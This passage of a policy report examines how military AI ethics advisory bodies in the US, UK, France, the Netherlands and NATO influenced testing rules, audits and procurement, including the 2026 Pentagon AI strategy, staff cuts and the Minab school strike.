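The strategy must include accuracy, precision and recall among its measures. In the earlier example of drones filming 100 armoured vehicles and 50,000 civilian ones, the software flagged 90 armoured vehicles and 50 civilian ones. Its recall, the share of armoured vehicles it found, is 90%. Its accuracy, the share of all vehicles it labelled correctly, is 99.9%. But its precision, the share of flagged vehicles that were armoured, is only 64%. Accuracy alone would not show that more than a third of the flagged vehicles were civilian. The manual sets no minimum for any of the three measures and leaves that decision to each programme.

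Technical measures may also not correspond directly to performance in real operations, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which recommended that testers revise their measures as they learn.

Only part of the manual clearly derives from the Defense Innovation Board:

| Testers' task | Probable origin |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the system against the five principles | The board, through Esper's adoption in 2020 and Hicks's memo in 2021 |
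| Keep testing after fielding | The board asked for this, but the Defense Science Board had done so in 2016 |
| Hide some test data from developers | Standard practice in machine learning |
| Record data sources and model limits on cards | Machine learning research from the late 2010s; it also serves the "traceable" principle |
| Attack the model | Computer security and machine learning research; the board also discussed such attacks |
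| Provide ways to disengage the system | The 2012 directive, for weapons; the "governable" principle extended this to other AI |

The manual also restores "robustness", which the Pentagon's lawyers had replaced with "effectiveness" in the principles. Testers must now use unfamiliar examples to show that a system is robust when conditions change. The testers may have taken this requirement from machine learning rather than from the board, since any specialist would have recommended it. The manual's own measures do not include comparison with human performance, which the board had wanted in its benchmarks.

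### The toolkit

The manual refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit "for specifics" on the ethical principles. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released the toolkit, an online collection of guidance, in November 2023. It takes a project team through six steps, which include identifying the project's risks, turning them into requirements, recording decisions and monitoring the system in use. The office based it partly on the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets and partly on civilian frameworks, so lessons from the unit's trials with suppliers could reach the rest of the department.

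Testers have to show that a system aligns with the principles, but the office presented the toolkit that explains how as voluntary. A team could measure whether an image classifier makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others, or it could instead write a paragraph about its commitment to fairness.

Testers also have more detailed advice. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, said in a webinar for testers that manuals set requirements and guidebooks explain how to meet them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came from the office for developmental testing, to which the board had assigned its recommendation on test methods. A companion volume on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. These documents are good evidence that the Pentagon took up the subject,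 but they appeared more than five years after the board's recommendation, which makes it difficult to credit the board with any specific part of them.

### Ten projects and an idle council

The best evidence on whether people follow the procedures comes from auditors at the Government Accountability Office. They surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In four cases, respondents said none of the project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, which are its broad aims for putting the principles into practice. In three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output.

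The 10 projects are a small sample, and the auditors did not choose them to represent all the Pentagon's reported uses of AI, which numbered 378 by February 2026, according to GAO. The answers are also self-reported. But officials have little reason to understate their compliance to an auditor, so the unfavourable answers are more credible than the favourable ones. Five years after Hicks ordered the Pentagon to include responsible AI in all applicable requirements, at least some projects apparently had no such requirement.

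The Pentagon office in charge, which was supposed to help, had filled only three of its 10 authorised Responsible AI positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and has no charter. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI.

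The gap affected staff elsewhere. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and the air force struggled to find out what others were doing while it built its own oversight system. The auditors recommended defining the council's role and dealing with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon accepted both recommendations. The auditors also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out their earlier recommendations on AI.

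An older audit, published by the Pentagon's inspector general in June 2020, reported a more basic failure to consistently protect data and systems among military offices and contractors developing AI. Weaknesses included poor passwords and too little network monitoring. The audit covered security and governance, not ethics, but a tester cannot rely on the "traceable" principle if an intruder could have altered the training data unnoticed.

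Weapons testing in general has a related weakness. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's testing policies, including that testers help shape programmes from an early stage. The department agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. Testers who arrive late can still find faults, but by then a fault in the training data may be too expensive to fix.

### The cuts to the testing office

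On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the AI testing manual took effect, Hegseth cut most of the civilian posts in the office that wrote it, limiting the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year.

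Counts of the testing office's earlier staff differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites an official who put it at 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the auditors counted 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled. Some posts later returned, and figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 30 civilian positions in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Most of the increase was in cyber assessment and in space and strategic warfare.

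The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although some of those it removed had been cancelled or merged. The workload per person still rose, very roughly from 2.5 programmes for each filled civilian post to almost six for each of the 30 remaining positions.

GAO interviewed the office's action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons. They said they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They lost access to central test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and had less secure space for classified work. The officers had an interest in defending their office, but the auditors also examined staffing data and documents, which support their account of the workload.

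Former officials were less alarmed when Hegseth announced the cuts. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), they thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. The armed services still run the tests, and a smaller office can still object to a bad one. But the services also want the weapons, which is why Congress put the office outside their control.

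Nobody has published a study measuring how the cuts affected AI testing, and the auditors' findings cover weapons in general. The cuts probably weakened AI testing. Under the AI manual, the director approves exceptions to the testing rules only for systems on the oversight list, so a programme that leaves the list no longer needs the director's approval to skip a step. The office may also have lost expertise. In 2023 it had a deputy director for emerging technologies and an AI officer, both named as sponsors in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). The 2025 reorganisation abolished the senior deputy director positions, and it is unclear who now does this work.

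Programmes can also buy prototypes through a faster route, which Congress did not explicitly place under the office's oversight. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts, according to a letter from lawmakers that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published. Action officers told the auditors they feared the services could use this route to avoid tests. Congress had ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, which might have answered some of these concerns. But the office missed the deadline and had not submitted the report by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

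### Generative models

The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or plans, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The plan was to add both once test methods had matured, but the military used generative AI before the manual covered it. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, American commanders used Anthropic's generative model Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

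The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing rules not required by statute. The duty to evaluate a system against the five principles rests on memos from a Secretary and a Deputy Secretary rather than statute, so the board could presumably waive it.

Kane and Chaudhry approved of removing old obstacles but argued that the department had not correspondingly expanded its ability to evaluate models. In May 2026 the department increased the number of companies allowed to supply such models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Thirty days may be enough to run automated tests on a new version of a familiar model, but it is probably too short to assemble realistic secret test data for a new task and observe tired operators using the system. Those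 are the parts of the manual most likely to reveal overreliance on the system.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Most new autonomous weapons need another check under Directive 3000.09. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development starts. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

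Suppose a company offers a drone that finds and attacks tanks without anyone approving each attack. At the earlier review, officials would mostly examine plans, such as how a commander will limit the search area and how the military will test that limit. By the later review, they should have test results. If the drone left its area in three of 200 trials, they would have to decide whether to accept that or send the drone back. The AI testing manual supports this process by requiring test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies.

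The Pentagon does not seem to have published the number of weapons its officials have reviewed, approved, waived or refused. In November 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment. Congress has since ordered annual reports to its defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of such weapons, so members may know more than the public.

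A published total would still be hard to interpret, because the rule could change a weapon's design without any official refusing anything. The maker of the tank-hunting drone could avoid the review by having an operator approve each target, since the directive would then normally treat the weapon as semi-autonomous. That influence would come from the 2012 directive, not from the Defense Innovation Board, whose principles entered the directive only in 2023.

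### What the British officers reported

In October 2025 the British ministry published *Laying the Groundwork*, a summary of the assurance statements that senior officers submit each year under JSP 936. It lists 17 organisations, from the army, navy and air force to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, but combines almost all their answers and attributes comments to only two. The army wrote that oversight should not be "overly bureaucratic", and Defence Equipment and Support, which buys the forces' equipment, wrote that nobody should understate the difficulty of acquiring and checking AI responsibly.

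| Subject | What the officers reported | What the summary leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Most organisations include AI in their strategy; a minority do not yet use it | Which organisations, and how many systems |
| Training | Over half have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics | How many people completed it |
| Risk | Practice varies but is "appropriate to ethical risks held" | The ratings, and any project that went to ministers |
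| Outside advice | Most have sought external challenge | Who gave it and what changed |
| Suppliers | Some take great care; contract terms need to be more consistent | Test results and rejected products |
| Staff | The shortage of qualified people is the main difficulty | The number of vacancies |

The Ministry of Defence also reported that several organisations had updated their internal policies because of the rules, and that some had added the requirements to their existing checks. This is modest evidence that staff are following the procedure. The ministry's admissions are more convincing than its praise, because a ministry that only wanted to look good would have had little reason to call its own work "formative" or to report that it still had to turn policy into usable guidance for particular systems.

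The statements are supposed to rest on auditable evidence, but the ministry published neither the statements nor the evidence, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion that the level of oversight matches the level of AI activity. The closing summary promises action on the report's recommendations without listing any. The officers do not test or certify systems, so even a perfect statement from the army would show only that somebody is responsible for checking its targeting software.

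The summary describes one promising practice, in which some units have appointed local AI officers who pass concerns to the senior officer, much as safety officers report accidents. If the ministry counted those concerns and published what it did about them, outsiders could begin to see whether the rules affect equipment.

### Looking for a changed system

Evidence of a change to an American weapon would most likely appear in the testing director's unclassified annual reports, which described how major weapons performed. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed them all from the office's website, according to the lawmakers' letter. It then ended public reporting, according to Terrill (2026), *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has archived the old reports and oversight lists, so researchers can still search them for AI systems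 that failed. Failures in systems tested under the new manual will be much harder to find.

In 2020 Deasy and Shanahan promised not to field a capability that did not meet the principles. No public case shows the Pentagon refusing a system to keep that promise or knowingly fielding one in breach of it. The closest case to a refusal is still the Defense Innovation Unit's account of unnamed officials who came to doubt that an AI system was worth maintaining.

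A failed test would not necessarily show that the advisers had influenced the programme. If software mistakes ambulances for army trucks, testers can fail it for poor performance under rules decades older than the AI principles. The board's influence would be clearest if a system performed well but testers rejected it because nobody could establish where its training data came from, or because it made far more mistakes about one group of people than another.

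## What survived when advisory bodies were suspended or replaced

Few public records show a military refusing or redesigning a system, but changes of leadership offer another way to judge how firmly the military adopted the advisers' ideas. Staff may follow an idea to please the leaders who back it, but after those leaders leave, staff keep following it only if a rule requires it, a budget funds it or they have come to see it as part of the job.

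Continued funding is better evidence that an advisory body's work still has support than a rule that was never repealed, because governments renew most budgets every year and a project that nobody defends can lose its funds within months. Working habits are the most fragile, since they are lost when the people who have them leave.

The French committee has not been suspended or replaced, and it continued after Parly left office in 2022. The American board lost its members in 2021 and again in 2025, and the British ministry replaced its panel in 2026.

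### The 2021 suspension

On 30 January 2021, eight days after taking office, Austin stopped the work of the Pentagon's advisory boards and dismissed members whom his predecessors had appointed. The dispute was over who sat on the boards rather than AI. Austin's spokesman, John Kirby, said a rush of appointments in the last months of the Trump administration had helped drive the decision.

The Defense Innovation Board was still suspended in May 2021, when Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and the Pentagon set up the working council that coordinates responsible AI. Austin named Michael Bloomberg as the board's next chair only in February 2022. The plan that followed in June divided the work into 64 tasks, according to GAO. The principles no longer depended on the people who had written them, since officials began their most serious work on them while the board could not meet.

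The principles had also survived the change from a Republican administration to a Democratic one, as many policies do not. But this did little to test their durability, because Hicks wanted to keep them.

For at least a year, the board could not follow up with officials or ask them why the 2021 memo left out its reliability benchmarks and university research programme. It might not have asked anyway, since it had recommended that the Joint AI Center assess progress.

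### Dismissals and a merger

Joe Kasper, Hegseth's chief of staff, paused the boards again on 7 March 2025 for a 45-day review, as Bertuca reported in *Pentagon launches review of advisory boards* (2025). He exempted only committees whose members the President or Congress appoints. Each sponsoring office had 14 days to report its board's costs, its members and what had become of its recommendations. The office also had to explain in one page how the board's advice had benefited the country and fitted Hegseth's priorities, including "restoring the warrior ethos".

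The submission on the Defense Innovation Board would give the Pentagon's own account of whether the board had changed anything. Kasper required all submissions to be unclassified, but the department does not seem to have published them.

On 23 April Hegseth dismissed the members of all the boards under review. In the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), he wrote that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes", and he gave sponsors 30 days to propose new members. Jones (2025) reports in *Pentagon chief removes service members of panels subjected to a recent review* that Hegseth's spokesman also mentioned the efficient use of resources.

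Neither order singled out AI ethics. The only committee Kasper marked for closure dealt with diversity and inclusion. The services refilled other technical boards that they used, and the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force appoints 14 members to Scientific Advisory Board* reports one example. The dismissals are therefore unlikely to have been a reaction to the AI principles.

In January 2026 Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board. The Department of War said it was leaving behind an "alphabet-soup era" of overlapping groups that delayed results. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) stated that the new board would take over the missions of the two old boards, which the department would then terminate.

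The Department of War still pays for advice after the merger. The new board costs about $7.1 million a year, according to its charter, which the department filed on 25 February. It has two permanent subcommittees. One looks for ways to preserve American "operational dominance", and the other advises on innovation and emerging technology. The charter does not mention AI ethics. But the old board had no ethics duty either, and it wrote the AI principles because the Pentagon asked it to. Hegseth or his deputy could make a similar request of the new board at any time.

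There is no public sign that defence ethics advisory bodies have changed military AI programmes. The Department of Defense said the closed meeting of the Pentagon's new science and innovation board in May 2026 was about the status of a missile test site in the Pacific. A former senior defence official thought the board should examine "all aspects of AI", including ethics, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

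### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy, a memo of 9 January 2026, challenged the principles more directly. In it, the Department of War (2026) promised to clarify "Responsible AI" by replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also required models to be free from supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

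Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memo neither mentions nor revokes the five principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the memo also leaves the Pentagon's existing preference for human control in place, which could lead commanders to interpret that preference differently or ignore it. The article called this preference "meaningful human control", but the directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard.

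An administration official told Defense One that the Pentagon, rather than its suppliers, should decide on safeguards within the law, and that who would write those safeguards was a separate question. The argument about suppliers was reasonable, because an elected government has a better claim than a software firm to decide how its army fights. The policy soon led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

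Lawfulness is a lower standard than the Pentagon's AI principles. The "traceable" principle requires a record of where a program's training data came from, which the law of war does not. An "any lawful use" clause limits what the supplier can forbid, but officials can still require that record in the same contract. The standard also depends on who decides what is lawful, and Hegseth replaced several of the most senior military lawyers in February 2025.

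"Equitable" is probably the principle most at risk. Suppose an image classifier mistakes men in traditional dress for fighters more often than it does men in jeans. Measuring the difference is ordinary quality control, and it could save lives. A project manager who has just read that diversity and "social ideology" have no place in the department may still skip it. There is no public case of anyone doing so.

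### Staff, and what remains of the principles

In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level, so that it reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes him as saying the move was meant to carry out a White House directive to drive the adoption of AI. Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, said the change had made the office "more prominent" and able to move faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

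By then, the office had lost many senior leaders and technical staff in what MeriTalk described as a wave of departures from the start of the second Trump administration. According to budget papers quoted by DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, the office's chief technology officer "no longer exists or manages resources". The loss of responsible AI staff was part of this much wider loss, even though AI, the office's subject, was a presidential priority.

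Some of the decline began before Hegseth arrived. The long gap in the responsible AI council's meetings started under the Biden administration and ended under Hegseth. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the CDAO was overdue on both its AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy.

| | What persisted | What lapsed or changed | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
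| The five principles | In October 2026 GAO still described responsible AI as the way the Pentagon implements them | The January 2026 strategy omits them | Whether officials have waived them for any project |
| Assigned duties | In January 2026, guidance still gave responsible AI roles to the CDAO and the armed services | The CDAO must align its guidance with the new strategy | What it has rewritten |
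| Staff | Three of 10 authorised posts had someone in them in February 2026 | Seven were empty | How many were empty before 2025 |
| The council | It meets again | It missed more than half a year | What it has decided since |
| The advisory board | A successor has its mission | Its members and separate existence | Whether anyone has asked the successor about AI ethics |

On its website in 2026, the CDAO still called its systems "secure and responsible" and people the "ultimate decision-makers", but such wording is easy to keep. The unfilled posts are stronger evidence. A department that depended on the principles to approve its systems would have had trouble working with only three people. The department kept working, which suggests that the principles had not become a required step for projects.

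One former official told Defense One that this mattered little, because bad software will not reach the troops as long as testing standards stay high. The official called the surrounding policy "window dressing". This is partly right, but testers can reject software only for faults they look for, and the Pentagon had halved the office that oversees the testers. The ten projects in GAO's survey included weapons for target recognition and counter-camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). It is unclear whether those were among the projects without responsible AI requirements.

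A law would have protected the principles better than a memo, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute. Congress has shown some interest in responsible AI. A Senate report on a version of the 2025 defence bill asked for the review of it that GAO published in October 2026.

### Britain's AI Expert Advisory Group

The British change is much less well documented. In autumn 2026, Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reported that the ministry had replaced its AI Ethics Advisory Panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The ministry does not seem to have published the new group's start date, remit or membership, and the group had reportedly not met by November 2026.

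The date is known only roughly. The panel held its last recorded meeting on 3 December 2025. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence's website still described the panel in the present tense. However, the page named the Second Permanent Secretary as chair, although the chief scientific adviser had stood in for the December meeting, so it may have been out of date.

Drone Wars UK commented that the ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics. The new group's name is weak evidence for that, because the old panel included an arms company employee and the head of an analytics firm, and the new group could include philosophers. A published list of members would settle the question.

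For this episode, the record looks like this:

- **Persisted:** The ministry has not publicly withdrawn the 2022 principles or JSP 936, its compulsory rules on dependable AI. The senior officers responsible for AI still have to send in their annual statements.
- **Lapsed:** The ministry no longer has a standing panel on AI ethics with named members and published minutes. The panel had begun to advise on revising the 2022 policy and had asked to meet more often.
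- **Unknown:** The ministry has not said whether any members moved to the new group, whether that group will publish minutes, or who is now advising on the revision.

Project teams never had to consult the panel, so the ministry could replace it without amending any procedures, and the rules could stay in force. This made continuity easier, but it also shows how little the ministry had built the panel into its decisions.

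Exemptions may be a bigger threat to JSP 936. The ministry gave a new unit, Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Development), £100 million to speed up the military's use of AI, and ministers exempted it from "standard financial and procedural controls", according to Drone Wars UK. It is unclear whether those controls include the ethical risk assessments in JSP 936. If they do, the assessments still apply to most of the ministry but not to the taskforce.

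### War, money and general reform

The war with Iran does not explain the American changes, because they came before it. Hegseth dismissed the board members ten months before the campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and he signed the AI strategy seven weeks before it. The strategy included an instruction to staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war", so competition with other powers and the expectation of a future conflict may well have influenced him. War could have played a larger part in Britain, where the panel disappeared after the Iran campaign had shown how quickly AI could produce targets.

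Saving money cannot explain much of why either country suspended or replaced its advisory body. The new American board has a budget of millions, and the British panel's members gave only about two hours a quarter. Britain was also spending more on military AI. Its June 2026 investment plan included over £5 billion for military AI systems and £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026).

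General reform explains more, and in the United States it accounts quite well for the dismissals and the merger, because Hegseth treated dozens of boards the same way. It does not explain the passage on responsible AI, which was a deliberate choice about that subject.

The British defence ministry was also reorganising its outside bodies. In April, Pollard (2026) told parliament in *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* that the ministry had closed its committee on the medical effects of less lethal weapons because it no longer needed the advice. It had reclassified two others, on medical compensation and nuclear research, as departmental expert committees, and Pollard promised that both would keep their remit, staff and members.

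He did not mention the AI panel, which was too informal to count as an arm's length body. The reform may still have encouraged officials to close it, which would fit the aim of returning "policy oversight to Ministerial control". The statement promised continuity elsewhere, but no similar promise about the AI panel seems to be public, so the ministry may not have intended the panel's work to continue.

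Political turnover may account for some of the silence. In the summer of 2026 Britain changed its prime minister and had three defence secretaries. A group that has not met may be waiting for a minister to approve its members, in which case the delay would not be deliberate.

### The civilian data ethics board

In September 2023, the British government closed an independent civilian board of eight experts that advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which had helped the defence ministry write its AI principles. The government made no public announcement and edited the board's web page in a way that did not alert subscribers, according to Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board*. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, had "strong suspicions" but said nobody had consulted him.

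The government said that the members' fixed terms had ended and that it now wanted a broader group of experts without a formal board. At the same time, it appointed advisers from industry, universities and national security to its new taskforce on frontier AI. A former senior official at the centre complained that ministers had never been willing to make public bodies use the centre's work.

But the board's work continued after it closed. Six days later, the centre was still advising the defence ministry's panel on how to apply its principles. The board had also advised on a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. In February 2024 the government announced that it would make this standard compulsory for central departments, though they were slow to comply. The standard could continue without the board's members because civil servants ran it, it had a website, and it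 was included in other departments' paperwork.

Expert groups in British government are often short-lived. One on the National Data Library, a project to share public data, lasted only a year, ending in September 2026, according to the government's page *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026). The government still uses ethics panels in civilian work. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* describes a panel with an independent chair and 14 outside members, which first met on 2 March 2026 with a minister present. The government has published that panel's purpose, size and first meeting date, but the defence ministry has not yet done the same for its new group.

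## Which powers go with influence, and what this implies for advanced military AI

Five powers might have made the British panel harder to replace: access to classified programmes, control of its own agenda, publication of its advice, a government duty to reply, and the power to delay or refuse a programme. The American, French and British bodies could not demand a reply or delay a programme, so it helps to compare them with bodies that work differently.

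### Dutch councils, a NATO board and an aircraft forum

Two standing councils in the Netherlands, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law, may choose the subjects they advise on. Dutch law requires ministers to tell parliament what they think of the advice, normally within three months.

In October 2015 the councils jointly published *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*. They argued that people can keep meaningful control by deciding when and where to launch a weapon, provided they know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings. They saw no need for a moratorium. The government agreed with most of the report in its March 2016 reply and later used the councils' definition of an autonomous weapon at the UN talks in Geneva. That definition covers only a weapon that attacks targets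 matching preset criteria after a human has launched it knowing that nobody can stop the attack. The tank-hunting drone would therefore not count as an autonomous weapon if it had a working abort button.

In December 2021 the councils advised the government to seek an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for partially autonomous ones. Ministers accepted the distinction in June 2022. A month later the Netherlands co-sponsored the working paper with France, Germany and others that proposed the same two-part structure. Both Dutch replies came late, but anyone can compare them with the advice, which is not possible for the French opinions. The 2015 definition is also unusually clear evidence of influence, because the councils published it before the government used it. Neither exchange seems to have changed a Dutch weapons purchase.

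NATO's Data and AI Review Board has a more technical job. Defence ministers created it in October 2022 to help allies apply six principles of responsible AI that NATO had adopted the year before. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard, which it planned to finish by the end of that year. A certificate would matter if armies refused to buy software without one, but each ally buys its own software, and NATO cannot make any of them require a certificate. There seems to be no public list of systems that have passed or failed.

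The Future Combat Air System is a French, German and Spanish project for a fighter that would fly with drones. In 2019 Airbus, one of its main contractors, and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, founded a forum on the responsible use of new technologies in the project. No ministry appointed it, so it is not an advisory body in the usual sense. The forum brings academics and think tank researchers together with company engineers and officials from the German defence and foreign ministries. France and Spain have been much less visible in it.

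The forum started about 20 years before the aircraft was due to enter service, when design changes are still cheap. Airbus engineers took a checklist from the European Commission expert group on which Metzinger had sat and applied it to possible uses of AI in the aircraft, including target recognition. The partners then developed an "Ethical AI Demonstrator", a simulated targeting task that lets engineers study how an operator works with the software. None of the ministries' advisers has come this close to an engineering product. But no published requirement for the aircraft seems to derive from the demonstrator. Airbus and its French partner Dassault have also argued for years over who should lead the fighter, so there may never be an aircraft to check for the forum's influence.

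### Powers and effects

| Body | Classified access | Own agenda | Advice public | Reply required | Can delay or refuse | Best-documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Innovation Board | Some | No, officials approved it | Yes | No | No | AI principles, which later reached the directive on autonomous weapons and a 2020 tender |
| French committee | Yes, with clearance | Yes | Yes, if the minister agrees | No | No | The SALIA category; wording in France's 2025 submission to the UN |
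| UK panel | Officials chose the evidence | No | Minutes only, after outside pressure | No | No | Changes to the 2022 principles and probably to drafts of JSP 936 |
| Dutch councils | Not evident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The definition that the Netherlands used in Geneva |
| NATO board | Unclear | Allies set its main tasks | Little | No | No | Work on a certification standard |
| Combat aircraft forum | Depends on Airbus and the ministries | Yes | Yes | No | No | A targeting demonstrator |

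The last column contains no weapon that a ministry cancelled, delayed or redesigned.

Access to secrets does not obviously produce influence. The French committee has the widest access, yet its clearest effects are a category and some diplomatic wording. The Dutch councils had similar effects and appear to have worked from open material. Cleared advisers may have had more effect in private, where nobody outside the ministry could see it.

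Publication, by contrast, makes influence easier to detect. A researcher can match a published opinion with a later policy, but cannot do so with a remark in a closed meeting. Bodies that publish will therefore look more influential in any such table, even if those that advise in private matter just as much.

The evidence that a power increases influence is slightly better for the duty to reply than for the others. A defence ministry that already wants to listen may give its advisers generous powers, so those powers may reflect its attitude rather than cause the influence. The Dutch duty comes from general rules for advisory councils, so it doesn't reflect the defence ministry's attitude to this particular advice. But the replies mostly agreed with the councils, so they provide little evidence on whether having to answer changes a reluctant minister's mind.

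None of the six bodies has a veto. Research ethics committees do, but only over studies that ministries can usually do without. Their vetoes therefore don't show that a ministry would let a body keep a veto over a missile programme after using it once.

A more basic weakness of these comparisons is that the table covers six bodies at most, while five powers that a body either has or lacks make 32 possible combinations. The countries also differ in their parliaments, their arms industries and the wars they fight. Outside pressure helped get the British minutes published, which suggests that the institutions around an advisory body may matter as much as its own rules.

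### What advanced AI changes

Most of the advice assumes a system that engineers design for one job and test before soldiers use it. General-purpose models do not fit this pattern well. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The same kind of model can summarise supply reports and rank targets. A ministry can hardly list a model's "defined uses" before buying it, as the Pentagon's "reliable" principle requires, when staff keep finding new ones. The ministry also did not choose the training data.

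Countries that import their models have the added difficulty that foreign developers decide the models' basic behaviour. For Britain, those decisions are made in California, whatever principles British advisers write. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe worries in Westminster about an American "kill switch" and about dependence on an ally that some policymakers do not trust.

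Approval also goes out of date quickly. The district court found that Anthropic's models do not change after delivery. To update one, the company trains a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approving. This gives officials a clear point at which to check each model, but the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release. The American board took 15 months to produce its principles, and the French committee took about as long over its opinion on autonomy. A ministry that fielded a new model every three months would have fielded five in that time. Advisers cannot keep up by reviewing each model, so they could more usefully help decide which tests every model has to pass and which changes are large enough to require a new trial with human operators.

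Language models can also act as agents, using other software to carry out a task in many steps without asking for approval at each one. Suppose an officer asks an agent to tidy a target file. It searches 40 databases, merges the records, deletes what look like duplicates and presents a neat page, which the officer approves. But at step 23 the agent treated a ten-year-old record as current, and the page doesn't show this. The off switch that the American board argued about would not help, because the officer would see no reason to use it. The officer would need to see the date and origin of each fact, and someone has to require that before the software is built.

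Weapons that act alone remain a concern. Cole and Wilkinson write that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented deaths of this kind in the war. But a much deadlier error that year apparently involved software that only advised people.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that AI was one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staff cuts, so the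 article's headline overstates AI's role. Analysts had reportedly relied on software for work that used to take people hours.

The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). All accounts of the causes therefore depend on leaks.

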